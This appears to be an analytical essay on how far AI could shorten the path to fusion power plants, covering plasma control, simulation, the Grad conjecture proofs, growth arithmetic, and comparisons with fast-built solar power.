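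Simulation can reduce the number of tests. Physicists can calculate displacements and helium production fairly well from nuclear data, but predicting when a real weld will crack is much harder. *Neutron-induced dpa* calls its own model of helium embrittlement "extremely simple," partly because the model ignores barriers that could slow the helium's movement. AI may produce better models, but engineers would still need to check them against tests on irradiated steel.

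The first plant could supply that steel. At 32 dpa a year, ARC would age steel about two to three times as fast as IFMIF-DONES, using fusion neutrons on full-size parts. Operators could place specimens near the plasma and examine them at every wall change. But an unexpected crack could let coolant into the vacuum vessel, which would be too radioactive for people to enter, and shut the plant for months.

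That risk grows if builders copy the plant before its wall has aged. If the number of plants doubled every year, there would be eight times as many after the first had run for three years. A flaw that took three years to appear would then be in all of them, but only one in eight would be old enough to show it.

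## What more intelligence could speed up

Besides waiting for steel to age, physicists and engineers developing a fusion plant spend years on design, prediction and control. AI has already made some of this work much faster. Whether that brings a power plant closer depends on how much of the schedule is spent thinking, and on how much building and testing better thinking could make unnecessary.

### What would still limit a very capable AI

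Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." It would consist of millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he expects intelligence to run into similar shortages. He lists five limits, and each has a counterpart in fusion:

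- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last. Large magnets take months to cool, however clever their operators are.
- Data may not exist. Nobody has measurements from a tokamak plasma that mostly heats itself.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead. Plasma turbulence may be one of them.
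- Laws, regulators and people's habits slow things down, as permits do for a power plant.
- Physical laws do not give way at all. A D-T reaction releases one neutron, and tritium decays at a fixed rate.

Amodei does not discuss fusion, but he gives a similar example from particle physics. Physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. ARC is in much the same position, since many of the open questions about it can't be answered without data from SPARC.

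He also thinks the limits would loosen with time, as AI invents new instruments and methods. In biology he expects major discoveries to come at least ten times as fast, partly because many past discoveries could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

Some past advances in fusion depended on experiments or manufacturing, while others came from thinking alone. German physicists came across H-mode in 1982 while running a tokamak, and no theory had predicted it. SPARC's magnets couldn't be built until manufacturers could make enough superconducting tape. But Matt Landreman and Elizabeth Paul found much better magnetic field shapes for stellarators, which are similar to tokamaks but twisted, and Landreman credited new software, according to the University of Maryland's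 *UMD Scientist Helps Fuel Hopes for Nuclear Fusion*. A smarter physicist might have found these shapes a decade earlier.

One reader in GreaterWrong's discussion of Amodei's essay asked how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be avoided, when AI would apply more intellectual labor than civilization has ever spent on a single topic. This is a fair objection to treating the list of bottlenecks as final, but it is less useful for estimating when a fusion plant could be built, because nobody can predict when an unknown shortcut will be found.

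### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, makes the most detailed case for a large speed-up. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the paper estimates that AI research effort would be growing about 25-fold a year when it caught up with the human total. Progress would grow more slowly than effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Even so, in the paper's model, a 600-fold rise in effort over ten years would be enough to produce a century's worth of technology in that time, and effort rises ten-million-fold in its conservative scenario.

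The paper also answers the objection that experiments take time. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thinking on designing the most informative experiments and analyzing the results. They could run many experiments at once, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. Later, robots would do the laboratory work. To allow for the delays that remain, the paper raises the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold. Even its conservative scenario exceeds that a thousand times over.

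This argument is persuasive for technology as a whole but much weaker for fusion. It relies partly on the fact that average progress does not depend on the slowest field. A century of progress could come mainly from mathematics, computing and simulated biology, even if particle physics stood still. The paper predicts slower gains where experiments are expensive or slow, and fusion experiments are both. The tenfold allowance for friction is also an assumption. It implies that a fixed amount of extra thinking can replace each missing experiment, but adding researchers cannot shorten a wall test that needs three years of neutron exposure.

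Better experiments could still save a lot of time in fusion. Adding hydrogen was a simple change that sped up tritium collection at MIT, and an AI that planned such tests well might find similar changes in fewer runs.

### AI at the controls

A tokamak plasma can become unstable within thousandths of a second, so computers have to adjust the magnets and heating. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained an AI to control the magnets using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and earns rewards for good results. The program practiced in a simulator, then controlled all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, sending new commands 10,000 times a second. Engineers usually design several controllers and tune them for each new plasma shape. With the AI, the researchers only had to describe the shape they wanted,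 and they tried unusual ones, including two separate plasmas in the same vessel. This made controllers faster to design but did not change how long a tokamak takes to build.

Two years later, Jaemin Seo and colleagues used a similar method on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to avoid tearing modes. In a tearing mode, the nested magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma break and rejoin as islands, which leak heat and can cause a disruption. A neural network trained on past pulses estimated the risk up to 300 milliseconds ahead. The controller then changed the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the risk low while holding the pressure high. Avoiding tearing modes saves machine time because it wastes fewer pulses and lowers the risk of damage.

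The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Princeton University have since built a general framework for such controllers, called PACMAN. It worked in five different experiments on a real machine, according to gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*. It made a decision every 20 milliseconds and in one experiment detected an instability about 200 milliseconds before it would have occurred, according to Kowal (2026), in *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą*. That left time for about ten decisions, and the controller avoided the instability. Complexity is less of an obstacle here than Amodei's list might suggest, because a controller doesn't have to predict turbulence far ahead if it can predict a fraction of a second ahead, act, and measure again.

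AI can also plan a pulse from start to finish. Today a designer proposes how the currents and heating should change over time, re-tunes the controller, runs a simulation and starts again. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) proposes training one controller that can control the plasma through its different phases, which would remove much of the re-tuning.

All these methods depend on data, and tokamaks produce very little. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) describes an AI model that imitates a tokamak. Its training set covers more than 8,000 pulses from over a decade of experiments, but they total only about 12 hours of plasma, or about 5 seconds each. If SPARC ran ten ten-second pulses a day, an illustrative rate, it would take about 14 months to add another 12 hours.

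### DeepMind and the SPARC schedule

Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the best test of whether AI has changed a fusion program's schedule, because it publishes its target dates and has worked with Google DeepMind for about five years. The two companies formalized their partnership in October 2025. Its stated goal included getting fusion power to the grid sooner, according to Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems partners with Google DeepMind* (2025).

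Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) work mainly with TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator. Researchers used to join together programs written in several languages, but TORAX runs the simulation as one fast calculation and can include AI models, as CFS's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* explains. This lets researchers run millions of virtual experiments before CFS's SPARC reactor starts, according to Digital Watch's *AI and fusion combine to accelerate clean energy breakthroughs*. DeepMind's AI searches for good combinations of fueling, heating and magnet current. Later it might help control the plasma during operation, for example by moving the plasma's exhaust around so that no part of the wall overheats.

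DeepMind's role is in modeling and operating SPARC, not in its core design, according to Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership*. When the partnership began, CFS expected to turn SPARC on fully in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). By July 2026, it expected only to finish assembling SPARC in early to mid-2027. The schedule slipped even though the AI work was going well, because crews still had to make and install the parts. ARC is still planned for the early 2030s.

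AI is more likely to save time once SPARC is running. SPARC's digital twin, its computer copy, is meant to predict the plasma between pulses and learn from each one, according to Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд*. Good predictions could let operators find the right settings in fewer pulses, so SPARC might reach a Q above 1 weeks or months sooner. Chief executive Bob Mumgaard told Blum he was optimistic that the twin would speed up ARC too. In the same interview, he said fusion would need another couple of decades to become a major source of electricity.

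### Faster simulation and design

The largest measured gains are in computation. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced software called cuPlasma, which cut the time for one large three-dimensional fusion simulation from four months to just over four days, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work*. The simulation divided space into more than 2.2 billion cells. The faster run used 60 of Nvidia's newest graphics processors instead of 60 conventional systems, so much of the gain probably came from hardware. A designer who needed ten such simulations, each based on the last, would wait about six weeks instead of more than three years.

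Other programs save time by approximating. GyroSwin is a neural network that imitates detailed simulations of plasma turbulence, which are among the most computationally demanding calculations in fusion. *Accelerating integrated modeling with surrogate-based optimization* (2026) uses fast approximate models to speed up simulations of a whole tokamak plasma. However, approximations inherit any errors in the physics they copy. The uncertainty about how well SPARC's plasma will hold its heat comes from gaps in measurement as well as from slow computers.

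Stellarators benefit most from better software because so much of the difficulty is in their shape. A tokamak is the same all the way around the ring, but a stellarator's magnets twist, and a small change in one can open a gap in the magnetic field through which helium nuclei escape before they heat the fuel. SciTechDaily reports a method that designs fields without such gaps ten times faster than the standard approach, with no loss of accuracy. Designers have traditionally chosen the plasma's shape first and then looked for magnets to produce it. Single-stage methods choose both together, which avoids shapes that need coils no factory could wind. *Single-Shot Single-Stage Stellarators* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to polish the code and draft the paper, with the researchers checking each change to the code themselves.

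Even with faster design, construction would still take years. The company Type One Energy plans to begin operating a stellarator in Tennessee in 2029, according to the American Institute of Physics. The machine will be about 12 meters across and will serve as a test bed for a later one that would produce electricity.

AI can search for materials in a similar way. In 2023 DeepMind's GNoME program predicted that about 380,000 new crystals would be stable. A search like this might suggest a better superconducting tape or wall alloy, but stability is only the first requirement. The tape would also have to work over kilometers of length, and the alloy would still need years of irradiation testing.

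### A conjecture that fell in two months

General-purpose AI models produced their clearest fusion result in September 2026. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad argued that a plasma could not sit smoothly inside nested magnetic surfaces unless its shape had some simple symmetry, such as that of a perfect ring. Stellarators lack such symmetry, so if Grad was right, the nested surfaces their designers assume could exist only approximately.

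*Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture* (Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) proved that smooth plasmas can exist with none of the symmetries the conjecture requires. In July 2026 the three mathematicians set up the problem and wrote a detailed plan for a counterexample. Under their guidance, two Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the finer steps of the proof and wrote a version that a computer could check. The plasmas in the proof differ from those in a practical stellarator because their magnetic field disappears along the center line and its lines loop only the short way around the ring.

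A second set of solutions looks more like a real machine. They were the discovery of GPT-6 Astra Pro, working with Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*. In a steady plasma the magnetic force has to balance the pressure *p* everywhere:

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇*p*, with ∇ · **B** = 0.

The simpler of his two families starts from a known ring-shaped field **B**₀ whose tension, (**B**₀ · ∇)**B**₀, is an unusually simple function of position, −(*x*, *y*, 4*z*). Stretching the field by √(1 + ε) in one horizontal direction and shrinking it by √(1 − ε) in the other leaves the tension unchanged, so the forces still balance, but the ring is no longer symmetric. Along each field line, *x* and *y* swing back and forth once while *z* does so twice, so the line winds around the center line twice and closes after one trip around the ring.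 In one example, the plasma's average pressure is 3.5% of the magnetic pressure, which is realistic for a fusion machine.

Others quickly built on these results. Qué!'s *Gemini 4 Argon tumba en horas una conjetura de fusión nuclear intacta* (2026) reports that in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon found candidates for more general solutions within hours, and that people then verified each step. Udinmwen's *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (2026) credits Gemini with helping to solve a 59-year-old mystery, but the first counterexamples had appeared a month earlier. In November *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) extended the result to plasmas tied in knots.

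A question that had been open for 59 years took about two months of work to answer, so AI can clearly speed up fusion theory a great deal. But the open question wasn't holding up any plant. Standard design programs have long assumed that nested surfaces exist, and Germany has run a large stellarator since 2015. Landreman calls it "reassuring" to know that such plasmas are possible in principle, and expects his formulas to be useful mainly for testing the programs. Similarly, the new Swiss model of the H-mode threshold answers a question from 1982 and may help operators choose settings, but ITER and SPARC were already under construction.

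### Government programs

Governments are now paying for more of this work. In September 2026 Britain and the United States agreed to link two fusion computing systems, SUNRISE and STELLAR-AI, according to UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026). Nvidia developed cuPlasma under the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy program that has grown to nearly 300 AI research projects in a year. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*. Doubling is far less than the tenfold speed-up Forethought expects after AI matches human researchers.

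These programs have not yet brought forward the date of any plant, but experts' expectations have shifted. AIP says better computing and high-temperature superconductors have created new optimism that pilot plants could run within a decade and that fusion could supply the grid by the mid-2040s. It isn't possible to tell how much of that optimism is due to computing, because the stronger superconducting magnets arrived at the same time.

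### How much time faster thinking would save

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a task can save no more time than that part takes. The same arithmetic applies to a fusion program. If a program takes *T* years, a fraction *f* of that time is thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the program takes

*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

Suppose that 40% of a ten-year program is thinking and that it becomes 100 times faster. The four years of thinking shrink to about two weeks, but the other six years remain, for a total of 6.04. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only the last two weeks. The 40% is purely illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it:

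| Share of the program that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 40% | 6.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |

A ten-year program could finish within 20 months, the most that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* allows, only if thinking made up 84% of the ten years. Finishing in nine months would require 93%. Faster thinking shortens a program only when other work is waiting for it, so speeding up a task like ITER's wall redesign, which runs alongside assembly, might save no time.

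No fusion project seems to have published such a split, but two schedules give a rough idea. Commonwealth Fusion Systems started in 2018, SPARC's physics design appeared in a journal in 2020, and the company expects to complete the machine in 2027. About two of the nine years, or 22%, came before the published design. The true share may be higher, because engineers kept designing parts after 2020 and had worked on the idea at MIT before 2018. ITER plans 79 months between closing the cryostat and starting D-T operation, including 27 months (34%) for research. That overstates the share of thinking, since physicists will spend much of the research phase running the machine.

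With these shares, thinking 100 times faster would cut a ten-year program to between 6.6 and 7.8 years. The 40% in the example therefore slightly overstates how much AI could help, at least for a tokamak whose basic physics people already understand. In a program that still lacked a working concept, thinking would take up a larger share of the time.

### When better design removes physical work

This calculation leaves out the physical work that better thinking can make unnecessary. A good simulation replaces some tests, a good design avoids rework such as ITER's, and a simpler machine has fewer parts to make. Helios, a stellarator plant design cited in *Generative modeling for fusion* (2026), uses flat coils, which are much easier to manufacture than twisted ones. Designers can choose flat coils because software can work out how to produce a twisted field from simple magnets. The robots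 in the scenarios would also do the remaining physical work faster.

The next table starts again from six years of physical work and adds the two weeks of thinking. It shows how long the program would take if better design removed part of the work and robots sped up the rest:

| Physical work removed by better design | Rest at today's speed | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
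| None | 6.0 years | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |
| A quarter | 4.5 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| Half | 3.0 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |

The best argument for a date like 2029 is that a ten-year program would fit into 18 or 19 months if AI halved the physical work and robots did the rest twice as fast. Neither change sounds impossible. ITER's crews have already more than halved the time they take to assemble a module.

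The argument is weaker if some of the work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose that one of the six years goes to cooling the magnets, commissioning, and tests that must run in sequence. If AI halves the other five years and robots then double the speed of that work, the program takes about 2.3 years, which is too long for the slowdown ending. A smaller machine would cool faster, but the first plant of its kind would still need some tests in sequence.

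Builders with enough resources could avoid part of that sequence by working in parallel. Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants SPARC's results before it completes ARC's design. A robot economy could instead start building several versions of ARC at once and abandon the ones that SPARC's results ruled out. This would save time but use more materials, some of which are scarce. Five plants with twice SPARC's radius and the same field would need about 100,000 kilometers of superconducting tape, perhaps a hundred times what SPARC received in an average year.

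## How fast fusion plants could multiply, compared with solar

A robot economy would need many fusion plants. ARC would supply 400 megawatts, so a terawatt, a little under a third of the world's average electricity use, would take 2,500 plants of that size, or about 11 doublings from a single plant. *AI 2027* has its robot economy double about once a year. If the number of plants doubled at that rate, starting with one in 2029, they would supply a terawatt in about 2040. Even the 38 gigawatts that the scenario gives for AI in 2026 would take 95 plants, or between six and seven doublings.

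A defender of fast timelines could reply that building new fusion plants doesn't have to depend on existing ones. If the factories that make their parts already exist, builders can start many plants at once. For example, if they started 100 plants every month and each took two years to build, they would finish the 2,500th four years after starting the first.

That reply is correct, but the industries that supply the plants have to grow first, and they need energy to do it. A hundred plants might need 2 million kilometers of superconducting tape and, at 2 kilograms of tritium each, about seven times the civilian stock.

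### Energy payback and construction time

The energy payback time is how long a power plant must run to produce as much energy as was used to build it. It limits how fast an economy can grow using only the energy from its own plants, and construction time lowers that limit further.

Suppose that an economy's power plants have a combined output of *P*, growing at a rate *r*, so that output is proportional to e^(*rt*). Each plant has a payback time of *p* years, and builders spend its energy an average of *L* years before it starts running. By then the economy will be larger by a factor of e^(*rL*), so it will be adding new capacity at a rate of *r* × *P* × e^(*rL*) per year. Building that capacity takes *p* times as much power today, which cannot exceed *P*. At the fastest possible growth, the two are equal:

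*r* × *p* × e^(*r* × *L*) = 1.

The doubling time is ln(2)/*r*. The lag *L* is roughly half the construction time, because builders use some of the energy at the beginning and some just before the end.

| Average lag | Doubling time if payback takes 1 year | If payback takes 0.1 year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 years | 0.07 years |
| 0.1 year | 0.76 years | 0.12 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 0.40 years |
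| 3 years | 2.0 years | 0.83 years |
| 5 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |

With a five-year lag, cutting the payback time to a tenth only about halves the doubling time. For a plant that takes ten years to build, shortening construction matters more than using less steel.

Nobody knows how long a fusion plant would take to generate the energy used to build it, but it could be well under a year. A 400-megawatt plant running continuously would generate 12.6 petajoules in a year, enough to make almost a million tonnes of ordinary steel. By comparison, ITER's tokamak weighs about 23,000 tonnes. Superconductors and enriched lithium take far more energy per kilogram than steel, and the buildings add to the total, but a year's output leaves a large margin for both.

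The first plants would probably do worse. *Plant efficiency* (2021) argues that early fusion plants will run below their rated power on average, which lengthens the payback. A plant that averaged a quarter of its rated power would take four times as long to return the energy used to build it. The formula also assumes that the economy puts all its energy into new plants. If it put in only a tenth, plants with a payback of 0.1 year would multiply no faster than the rate in the one-year column.

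### Solar power that doubles in weeks

The formula is a simplified version of one in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series that defends rapid growth of a robot economy. Its author is Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. He has a doctorate in physics and works mainly on biosecurity, according to Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*

Part 4 of the series compares how long different industries take to produce enough to replace their own equipment, including everything their suppliers need. With robots doing the work and factories running around the clock, steel mills take about 19 days and makers of machine tools take 29. Electricity takes much longer, about 1.6 years in an economy that runs entirely on today's solar panels, and that economy can double only about every 17 months. Fossil fuels would allow a doubling in about seven months, but reserves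 would run low after a few doublings, and the emissions would be enormous.

Binder then asks how much faster solar could grow if engineers designed it only for growth. Most of the mass of today's panels is there to help them survive outdoors for about 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help build its successors. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square meter, with two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. It has to last one year, and robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Batteries made mostly of iron ore would store energy for the night, and aluminum lines would carry the power 1,000 kilometers.

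This system would return the energy used to build it in about ten days. Including the factories and the time it takes to build them, Binder estimates that the energy supply could double every 16 days. In his other versions, with shorter lines or without storage, it doubles every 9 to 23 days.

Binder does not do the same calculation for fusion. He sets it aside in one sentence as speculative and likely to face "even worse large-facility lags" than fission. He also says that nuclear power, like solar, could in principle return the energy used to build it within days or weeks, so his objection is to the construction time.

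The formula supports him, though the comparison with today's solar is more favorable to fusion. With a payback of 1.6 years and a lag of 0.1 year, today's solar doubles in about 14 months. Fusion with a one-year payback could match this if each plant took 20 months to build. With a payback of 0.1 year, it could do so even if each plant took nine years. Matching the thin film would be far harder. Even if fusion had a ten-day payback, builders would have to finish each plant in five or six weeks, and cooling large magnets can take longer than that.

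### How far to trust the solar calculation

Binder's most questionable inputs are the factory construction times. He had an AI model, Claude, estimate these, and most of its estimates were two to three weeks. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder cites elsewhere as the best current practice. If every factory took that long, his equations would give a doubling time of about a month instead of 16 days, still far shorter than that of any plausible fusion program.

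The materials are less certain. Researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, and it would have to last 8,760, a full year. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55% to 50%, which the design could tolerate. A terawatt of the perovskite film would need about 90,000 tonnes of iodine, nearly three years of world production. Seawater contains plenty more, but extracting it would require new plants. Manufacturers have not yet made this kind of film at scale. A year of wind and hail might also destroy more of it than Binder expects.

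Replacing the film every year would take only about 3% of the output of a fleet that had stopped growing, assuming an energy payback time of ten days.

A reader of the series also pointed out that the four hours of battery storage assumed in an earlier part could not make solar power reliable. Binder agreed, and the design in Part 4 stores enough energy to last the night. The design does not store summer energy for the winter, so it works best in sunny places near the equator.

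Another reader thought that advanced computer chips might limit how fast the whole economy could grow, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and that chipmakers could compensate for long lead times by expanding production. He also admitted that he might miss a chip bottleneck because his data group chips into a larger industry. Their small share is only weak evidence against a bottleneck, because robots can't work without chips, however cheap the chips are.

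Even if the solar design works, the economy would not double in weeks. Binder calculates that with free energy and otherwise current technology, it could double only about every five and a half months, because machinery and steel would then limit growth. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. For solar to multiply faster than fusion, panels need only remain quicker to build than power plants, as they are today.

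### How fast energy industries have grown

In *Economic aspects of the deployment of fusion energy* (2019), Niek Lopes Cardozo, a fusion physicist at Eindhoven University of Technology, starts from what energy industries have done, whereas Binder works from what machines could do. Lopes Cardozo uses a growth model he developed with Guido Lange and Gert Jan Kramer. The model assumes that engineers have solved every technical problem and that customers will buy every plant.

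In the model, a new energy source first grows exponentially while its industry builds factories. This phase typically runs from about 100 megawatts to 100 gigawatts, or ten doublings. Growth then becomes linear, because investors will not pay for factories that would stand idle once the market is full. Past energy sources suggest that a doubling every 2.5 to 3 years is about the fastest an industry can sustain. At that rate, ten doublings would take at least 25 years, although solar's fastest doublings took closer to two years each.

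Lopes Cardozo doubts that fusion could sustain even this pace, because he expects a plant to take about ten years from the start of construction to full power. An industry doubling every 2.5 years would grow 16-fold in that time. Investors would have to order 16 times as many plants before seeing the previous generation run, and engineers could not apply lessons from one generation to the next. If the demonstration plant used older superconductors, for example, the next plants would probably use them too. He therefore also considers a doubling time of six years.

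Starting from one 400-megawatt plant, the growth would take:

| Doubling time | To reach 38 gigawatts | To reach 1 terawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 years | 11 years |
| 2.5 years | 16 years | 28 years |
| 6 years | 39 years | 68 years |

One projection he examines has 5,000 gigawatt-scale plants starting up between 2080 and 2100, or 250 a year. With a ten-year lead time, investors would have to pay for 2,500 plants before the first worked. The fission industry can build about ten reactors a year. Ward and colleagues estimate that supplying a fifth of the world's present energy would take about 10,000 fusion plants, each producing around a gigawatt of heat. In their example, ten plants are running in 2050 and the number grows tenfold every decade, reaching 10,000 in 2080.

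Much of this argument depends on investors, and a robot economy might not have any. A government that wanted power badly enough could pay for 2,500 untested plants and accept idle factories afterward, as governments did after the Second World War, so Lopes Cardozo's 2.5 years is not a firm limit on such an economy. His point about learning is harder to avoid, because even a government willing to order untested plants cannot learn from them until they run.

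Lopes Cardozo also suggests speeding things up by starting with a plant that is small and quick to build, even if it is inefficient. In his most optimistic case, a plant averaging 50 megawatts starts in 2030 and the industry doubles every 2.5 years. That plant matches what Helion plans for Orion, but the industry would still take until about 2066 to reach a terawatt. He says designers should try to make the first commercial plants cheap and fast to build instead of perfecting the thousandth.

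### What the plants would cost

Nobody has built a fusion plant, so the cost is unknown. *Too cheap to meter* collects estimates from 56 earlier publications, which average about $12,600 per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest, for a first magnetic plant and about $6,100 for the tenth. At the first-plant price, a plant the size of ARC would cost $5 billion. The free-market blog MasterResource reports that a recent study by researchers at ETH Zurich gives a range of $1,400 to $43,000 per kilowatt, or $0.6 billion to $17 billion for the same plant.

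How quickly the cost falls depends on the learning rate, the percentage by which it drops each time the total number of plants doubles. If the first plant costs *C* and the learning rate is *x*, then after *d* doublings a plant costs

*C* × (1 − *x*)^*d*.

The ETH Zurich study, by Lingxi Tang and colleagues in *Nature Energy* (2026), finds that cost projections usually assume learning rates of 8 to 20%. After comparing fusion with technologies of similar size and complexity, the researchers concluded that 2 to 8% is more realistic. Fusion plants are large and extremely complicated, and builders have to adapt them to each site, all of which tends to slow learning. *Too cheap to meter* calculates that the published estimates for mature plants imply learning rates above 30%, which it considers very optimistic.

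These differences become very large over 11 doublings. Starting from $12,600 per kilowatt:

| Learning rate | Cost per kilowatt of the 10th plant | Of the 2,500th plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $11,800 | $10,000 |
| 8% | $9,500 | $4,900 |
| 20% | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| 30% | $3,900 | $200 |

The last figure would make fusion cheaper than almost any existing power plant, which is a good reason to doubt that a 30% learning rate would hold over so many doublings.

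Egemen Kolemen, a plasma physicist at Princeton, replied that many analysts once expected solar power to stay expensive, and then Chinese production grew and prices collapsed. "We haven't built the thing yet, so we don't know," he said, in a quotation reproduced by the blog Live in the Future. The uncertainty is large, as he says, but solar manufacturers learned by making billions of nearly identical cells and could try out a change on the next batch, while fusion engineers would have to wait for the next plant. The cost of a small, mass-produced fusion machine might fall more like that of solar, and Tang and colleagues urge researchers to explore other designs.

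On present estimates, solar would also be cheaper. *Too cheap to meter* estimates that electricity would cost an average of about $115 per megawatt-hour from mature magnetic plants, $110 from laser plants and $144 from designs that combine magnets with compression. Nexithon Technologies' *The Firm-Power Crossover* (2026) reports that the International Renewable Energy Agency puts round-the-clock solar power, including storage, at $54 to $82 in the sunniest regions. The fusion figures are in 2018 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would probably widen the gap.

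Prices would mean less in a robot economy, which would pay no wages and might ignore interest, but they still give a rough idea of how much work and material a plant takes. Cheaper plants would not necessarily multiply faster. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) treats the number of plants an industry can build each year as a separate limit, which can hold fusion back whatever a plant costs.

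### What a special economic zone could waive

Licensing is a smaller obstacle for fusion than for fission, at least in the United States. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which also cover particle accelerators, instead of its much stricter rules for reactors. Congress wrote this approach into law a year later. Many states, including Tennessee, Virginia and Washington, can issue the licenses themselves. In September 2026 Tennessee granted one to Type One Energy for its Bull Run site, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026).

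A special economic zone could remove the license requirement, the county's approval and the wait for a grid connection. This might save little time for ARC, because Commonwealth Fusion Systems is dealing with its permits while it designs the plant and builds SPARC. It would save more time for a builder who already had a finished design and wanted to start a hundred plants at once.

The same waivers would help solar. Nexithon Technologies lists grid access, permits and financing as the main remaining constraints on round-the-clock renewable power. In a zone that removed them, a solar developer would mostly just need to make and install panels, while a fusion developer would still have to build the fusion machine.

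### The Hanford precedent

The B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, is the best precedent for building a new kind of nuclear machine quickly. On December 2, 1942, physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium that released about half a watt. The B Reactor, designed for 250 megawatts of heat, started its chain reaction about 22 months later, in September 1944. Two more reactors of the same kind followed within five months, because the builders had not waited to see how the first performed.

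Within hours of reaching power, the B Reactor unexpectedly began to shut down because xenon-135, one of its waste products, was absorbing neutrons. The engineers had cautiously included about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists asked for, and filling them solved the problem. This supports the case for building before everything is known, provided that the design has some margin and problems appear early. Damage to a fusion plant's wall, however, could take years to appear.

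Hanford took slightly longer than the maximum of 20 months allowed in the slowdown ending, but its builders had no superintelligence and almost no computers. If SPARC exceeds a Q of 1 at the end of 2027, a program as fast as Hanford's would have a larger machine running by late 2029, which would fit the scenario's date.

The comparison is too favorable to fusion in several ways. The Chicago pile kept its own reaction going, whereas a SPARC that barely passed a Q of 1 would still depend on outside heating. The B Reactor was also a much simpler machine, a stack of graphite blocks with fuel in aluminum tubes, cooled by water from the Columbia River. It needed no vacuum vessel or superconducting magnets, and it didn't have to breed its own fuel to keep running.

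Hanford's B Reactor made plutonium for weapons and generated no electricity. The first reactor to produce usable electricity lit a few light bulbs in Idaho in December 1951, nine years after the Chicago experiment. The first to supply a grid started near Moscow in 1954. Governments were in less of a hurry after the war, so a determined program could have been faster. Still, Hanford is a precedent only for making a large nuclear machine run, but a power plant also has to turn the heat into electricity and keep doing so.

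### Where fusion would still be useful

If solar is quicker to build and probably cheaper, a robot economy would need some other reason to want fusion.

The most obvious drawback of solar power is that panels produce nothing at night. Nautilus' *When Will Fusion Energy Light Our Homes?* points out that operators could turn a fusion plant on and off on demand, although renewable power will keep getting cheaper while fusion is being developed. Storage reduces this drawback. In Binder's design, batteries save energy overall when the power must travel 1,000 kilometers, because a line that carries a steady current needs much less aluminum than one sized for the midday peak.

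Long, dark winters are a better reason to choose fusion over solar. Princeton Engineering's *Fusion’s future in the U.S. could come down to dollars and cents* describes a model in which the northeastern United States is the most promising American market, because it has less sun and wind than other regions and little geothermal or hydroelectric potential. In the model, plants could also earn more by storing heat and selling electricity when prices are high, so the first ones could compete at a higher cost.

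Solar could grow far beyond today's energy use before running out of land. Binder's film would average about 40 watts per square meter at a sunny site, so matching ARC would take 10 square kilometers and a terawatt would take 25,000, about the area of Vermont. Supplying all the energy the world uses today, roughly 18 terawatts, would take 0.3% of the world's land, plus about a third more area to make up for storage losses. After eight more doublings, the film would cover all the land on Earth and produce about 6,000 terawatts. The race ending, with its panels across prairies and icecaps, is heading toward that limit.

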